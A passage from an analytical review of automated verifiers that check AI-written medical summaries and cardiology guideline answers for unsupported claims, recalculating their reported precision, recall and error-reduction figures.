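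| Negation | One text asserts what the other denies | The summary reports pneumonia, and the record rules it out |
| Implication | The summary gives a condition without the treatment that goes with it | The summary mentions pneumonia but not the antibiotics in the record |
| Mutual exclusion | The summary puts two incompatible states at the same time | The patient is on a breathing tube and breathing room air unaided |

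A claim that fails any rule gets the verdict "Not Supported".

The presence and implication rules look for missing facts, which few of the other checks so far can do. But the software gives verdicts only on claims in the summary, so it has no claim to mark when the summary omits an antibiotic. The implication rule instead marks the pneumonia claim "Not Supported", even though the patient had pneumonia. A doctor who sees that verdict beside a correct diagnosis would need the name of the rule to understand what was wrong.

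The numbers rule, like the World Bank's protocol, can compare a value with the wrong entry. The rule's published formula requires the same test and attribute, but not the same time. Suppose a patient's creatinine was 2.1 on admission and 1.2 at discharge, but the summary gives 2.1 at discharge. If the software compares this claim with the admission reading, the values match and the claim passes. The timing rule may not catch the error, because it compares the order of events. The software may be stricter than the formula, since the two readings in the researchers' example come from the same time.

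### What the scores refer to

Zeba and colleagues tested the rules on 104 summaries, which contained 3,786 claims. They report a precision of 0.8904 and a recall of 0.8234, but both figures are for *supported* claims. The precision is therefore the share of accepted claims that were right, not the share of flagged claims that were wrong. For errors, the recall was 69.5%. Together these figures imply roughly the following counts:

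| | Claim was right | Claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 2,340 | 288 |
| Flagged | 502 | 656 |

For finding errors, the precision was about 57% and the miss rate was about 11%. A doctor who relied on the published precision might expect nine out of ten warnings to be right, but more than four in ten were false alarms.

The study gives no separate precision or recall for any of the six rules, so it can't show whether the numbers rule works better than the timing rule, for example. The researchers did repeat the test with parts of the verifier removed, but the reported recall for supported claims fell. If a claim has to pass every rule, removing one can only let more claims through, so recall should have stayed the same or risen. Either the software combines the rules in some other way, or removing a part also changed another step.

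The reference labels are another weakness, because a clinician produced them by checking the software's verdict on each claim for mistakes. A reviewer who sees "Supported" beside a plausible claim may not search the record for a reason to disagree, so the labels probably favour the software. Clinicians had also checked the extracted claims beforehand, which would have removed some of the noise present in a fully automatic system.

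Two clinicians also graded the summaries as a whole. They found 97 of the 104 consistent with the record and gave 65 the top mark for accuracy, "fully supported". Yet the counts above imply about 944 wrong claims, or nine per summary. Some of these may be omissions, or slips that a reader of the whole summary would forgive, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on at least one of the two sets of judgements.

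### One judge for every kind of claim

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) uses a single general verifier. The language model Llama 3.1 70B splits a summary into claims, and a search finds up to 50 relevant facts in the patient's record. The same model then marks each claim as "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed" and writes a reason. It gets the same instructions whether the claim is about a dose, a date or a diagnosis.

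This lets VeriFact catch errors that nobody wrote a rule for. One summary stated that a patient "was intubated due to worsening septic shock". According to the nursing notes, doctors had inserted the breathing tube for a procedure, and VeriFact marked the claim as "Not Supported". The six rules might well have passed it if the record mentioned both the shock and the tube, because none of them checks causes. Zeba and colleagues leave causal reasoning to future work.

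VeriFact can't detect that a summary leaves out an antibiotic, because it checks only what the summary contains. Splitting the text into claims can also create errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and reported that they showed no heart or lung problem and no infection around the eyes. The model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound can't show.

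The reference labels are much better than those for the six rules. Chung and colleagues collected 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by clinicians and some by the language model. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours comparing the statements with the records, without knowing who had written each one. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference. In 478 cases all three chose different labels, so additional doctors decided.

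For the model-written summaries, VeriFact's best settings matched the final labels on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Two clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact therefore checks facts better than the average clinician.

That comparison is unfair to the clinicians. When two people disagree, often only one of them is wrong. If each clinician is right 94% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about

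0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7%

of claims. An agreement of 88.5% therefore fits an individual accuracy of about 94%, which is better than VeriFact's 88.8%. The same calculation for whole sentences gives about 92%, roughly level with VeriFact. Its scores also come from the best of 72 combinations of settings, chosen on the same statements, which makes them slightly too high.

The clinicians agreed far less about errors. Pairs of clinicians agreed on only 31–34% of the 3,402 statements that at least one clinician marked "Not Supported". A two-to-one split counts as 33% agreement, because one of the three pairs agrees. Allowing for the 478 statements on which all three chose different labels, all three must have chosen "Not Supported" for only about one in fifteen of the 3,402. The label covers partly supported claims as well as contradictions, which partly explains the disagreement. With so little agreement,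 any figure for a verifier's recall is uncertain.

The two studies can't show whether rules or a general judge work better, because they used different summaries and labelling methods. The six rules agreed with the reference labels on about 79% of claims, compared with 88.8% for VeriFact. A fair test would run both methods on VeriFact's statements, which Chung and colleagues have made available to other researchers.

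### An audit of 606 flagged claims

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) examined each flag raised by a general verifier. Their system answers doctors' questions about the guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology. Of the 160 test questions, 100 are about particular patients and are based on published cases, and 60 are about facts such as the threshold for an operation.

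GPT-5.4 first answers each question from memory, in six or seven sentences. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer into claims, compares each one with five passages from the guidelines, and marks it as supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrites the refuted claims, and the check repeats, with at most three rounds of correction.

The researchers tried four ways of finding the passages. One used large chunks of the guidelines, such as whole tables, and another used small chunks, such as single recommendations. The other two also used small chunks, but only from the right guideline or the right section of it. Three runs of each method produced 160 × 4 × 3 = 1,920 final answers.

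Across the four settings and three runs, the verifier refuted 606 claims on its first pass. The researchers audited them all by hand:

| Result of the audit | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 |
| The claim is right and the verifier was wrong | 235 |
| The claim is right according to another source | 50 |
| The claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 |

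Masimov and colleagues count only the 284 as real errors, which gives an overall precision of 47%. A doctor who needs the current edition might also count the last group, which would raise precision to 53%. Either way, treating every flag as an error would greatly overstate how many errors the verifier found.

Many of the 606 are repeats, because the same wrong claim can turn up in several settings and runs. Counting each only once leaves 160 distinct claims, of which 59 are real errors. The researchers use these 59 to measure recall:

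| Passages | Precision | Recall, one run | Recall, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large chunks | 44.7% | 35.6% | 71% |
| Small chunks | 46.8% | 37.9% | 71% |
| Small chunks, right guideline | 45.2% | 37.9% | 73% |
| Small chunks, right section | 50.6% | 41.2% | 80% |

The last setting did best, but the researchers had written each question from a particular section and pointed the software to it. A working system might lack this advantage, because a doctor may not know which section covers the problem.

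### Why the recall figures are too kind

The list of 59 errors is incomplete because the researchers audited only flagged claims. A wrong claim that every setting accepted in every run never entered the list, so missing it didn't lower any setting's recall. Combining all four settings gives a recall of 100% because an error is on the list only if at least one of them flagged it.

A blind review gives some idea of what is missing. The clinician on the team, a practising internist, judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. The sample deliberately included all 11 claims that a second verifier had disputed, out of a pool of 300, so a simple 5% would be too high. Correcting for this gives a miss rate of

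(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 3.2%,

with a 95% interval of 0.7–6.7%. Across the 14,274 claims that the verifier accepted, this comes to about 452 errors, but the number could be anywhere from 95 to 963.

The verifier flagged 284 errors and accepted an estimated 452 others, which gives a recall of 284/736, or 39% (interval 23% to 75%). The review sampled only claims marked as supported, not those marked "unverifiable", which also stay in the answer.

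The benefit of repeated runs is harder to judge. Three runs caught nearly twice as many of the 59 errors as one run, and only about 12% of the errors caught in each setting were caught in all three runs. Masimov and colleagues recommend three runs where recall matters, which would cost a few cents per question.

But each run apparently began with a newly written answer. If GPT-5.4 made a mistake in the first run and not in the second, the verifier had nothing to catch in the second run, yet this counts as a miss in the recall figure. The gain from 36–41% to 71–80% therefore reflects both the verifier's inconsistency and differences in the writer's mistakes from run to run. A user with one answer to check could gain much less from checking it three times. To measure that gain, the researchers would have to keep the answers fixed and repeat only the check.

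Repeated runs also add false alarms. Combining the flags from all settings and runs catches every error on the list, but only 59 of the 160 distinct flagged claims (37%) are real errors. Requiring at least three of the four settings to flag a claim raises the share of real errors to 51% but catches only 38 of the 59.

### Which checks could catch the errors

Most of the 59 confirmed errors are small changes to something that the guideline does contain:

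| Type of error | Number | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric threshold | 25 | Numeric cross-check against the right recommendation |
| Strength or logic | 14 | Claim-strength check, adapted to recommendations |
| Class of recommendation or level of evidence | 8 | Lookup of the recorded class or level |
| Population | 6 | Consistency check on which patients the recommendation covers |
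| False attribution | 6 | Lookup of the place that the answer cites |

The class shows how strongly the guideline recommends a treatment. Class I means doctors should normally use it, while Class IIa means they should consider it. The researchers stored the class and the level of evidence as separate fields when they converted the guidelines into records, so a program could look them up without using a language model to interpret a paragraph.

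The five errors that the clinician found among the accepted claims are similar:

| Error | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|
| A heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170 | Numeric cross-check |
| The same wrong threshold in another answer | Numeric cross-check |
| A blood-pressure target that excludes 130, although the guideline includes it | Numeric check that also compares the limits |
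| A Class IIa recommendation presented as Class I | Lookup of the recorded class |
| Advice on low-risk exercise extended to patients with other genotypes | Consistency check on the population |

The heart-rate threshold needs an exact comparison because, at 175, it is only 2.9% too high, and a 5% tolerance would accept it. A search for matching digits would miss the blood-pressure error because 130 occurs in both texts, so the verifier has to distinguish "below 130" from "130 or below". A scope rule wouldn't catch any of the five errors, since the system is meant to answer such questions.

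Masimov and colleagues estimate that a program comparing numbers and recommendation verbs would have caught four of the five. They propose such a program but didn't test it, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise by comparing correct thresholds with the wrong entries.

### Asking a second model

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 the same claims and passages as the original verifier. GPT-5.4 agreed with 383 of the 606 flags, including 234 of the 284 real errors. If the system acted only on flags from both models, its precision would rise from 47% to 61%, but it would miss 50 of the real errors. Requiring agreement also made Zubeldia's reviewer of scientific papers miss real errors.

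Of the 383 shared flags, 113 were on claims that the audit had classed as correct. GPT-5.4 may have repeated the verifier's mistakes, but some of the audit labels could also be wrong. The clinician reviewed the 62 claims that the researchers had provisionally classed as real errors, and rejected three. The study doesn't describe a similar review of the flags that the researchers blamed on the verifier. In the extreme case that all 113 were real errors, the verifier's precision would be about 66%, so the result depends heavily on who checks the labels.

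A second model can also re-examine accepted claims. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of the 300 in the sample, and three of those 11 were wrong, compared with two of the 89 others that the clinician reviewed. Disputed claims were about twelve times as likely to be wrong, so a hospital with little time for checking could sensibly check them first.

A second verifier would still miss many errors. Masimov and colleagues suggest that it could catch most of the remaining ones, because GPT-5.4 had refuted three of the five wrong claims. But the clinician reviewed every disputed claim and fewer than a third of the others. At the error rate found in the undisputed claims that were reviewed, all 289 undisputed claims would contain about six or seven errors. GPT-5.4 would then have caught three of nine or ten errors, or about a third. This estimate is very rough because it rests on so few errors, but it is fairer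 than three out of five.

GPT-5.4 had also written the answers. A model from another company might be better at catching mistakes that come from false information GPT-5.4 learned.

### How false alarms become errors

When a verifier only displays warnings, a false alarm wastes the reader's time, but in the cardiology system it triggers a rewrite. GPT-5.4 receives the refuted claim with a one-sentence reason and an instruction to fix the problem. For example, if an answer correctly gives a threshold of 170 beats per minute, the verifier might use a passage about another measurement and wrongly flag the figure as one that should be 190. GPT-5.4 may well change it to 190, and the verifier will then accept the wrong figure.

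The audit followed each distinct claim to the final answer. The table leaves out the claims that were right according to another source or that followed another edition:

| Outcome | 59 real errors | 75 correct claims flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ended up correct | 38 | 18 |
| Became weaker until the verifier accepted it | 8 | 17 |
| Became wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Stayed the same | 1 | 12 |
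| Still refuted after the last attempt | 6 | 8 |
| Varied between settings or runs | 2 | 5 |

Correction repaired nearly two thirds of the real errors, but it also introduced errors into one in five of the wrongly flagged claims. Weakening a claim is less harmful than making it wrong, but it can leave a doctor who asks for a threshold with only a vague sentence.

In the final answers, the verifier still refuted 76 claims. According to the audit, 27 of these had never been wrong and 49 were errors. Of the 49, the system had failed to fix 26, and its corrections had introduced 17 (35%). Three followed a different edition of the guideline, and three were new errors that the researchers don't attribute to correction.

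The 17 may be an undercount, because they include only errors that the verifier still refuted at the end. Elsewhere, the researchers count 44 flagged claims, including repeats, that correction made wrong. The other 27 were apparently in final answers that the verifier had accepted. GPT-5.4 wouldn't have flagged 20 of the 44, so asking a second model before each rewrite could have prevented some of these errors.

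The same problem affects the advice to use three runs. Each extra run finds more real errors, but also flags more correct claims for rewriting. These false flags matter less if a doctor reviews the flags and decides what to change.

### Testing the "order of magnitude" claim

Masimov and colleagues conclude that their system reduces false content "by roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 to 32. But the 284 are wrong claims, while the 32 are final answers with at least one genuine error. An answer can contain several wrong claims, so the two numbers aren't comparable. Against the 49 wrong claims that remained, the reduction is

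284 / 49 = 5.8,

or about sixfold. The 49 also include three claims that followed another edition of the guideline, a group that the 284 exclude. Leaving those three out gives 6.2, which makes little difference.

Neither number includes the errors that the verifier accepted at the start. The rewriter's instructions are to leave everything else in the answer alone, so most of those errors probably survived. Adding the estimates from the clinician's blind review gives a much smaller reduction:

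| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors accepted at first | 95 | 452 | 963 |
| All errors before correction | 379 | 736 | 1,247 |
| All errors after correction | 144 | 501 | 1,012 |
| Reduction | 62% | 32% | 19% |

The central estimate is that correction removed about a third of the errors. Even with the low estimate, the number of errors falls by a factor of only 2.6.

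The researchers report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but they counted only claims that the verifier still refuted. If the estimated 452 accepted errors were scattered at random across the 1,920 answers, about one answer in five would contain at least one.
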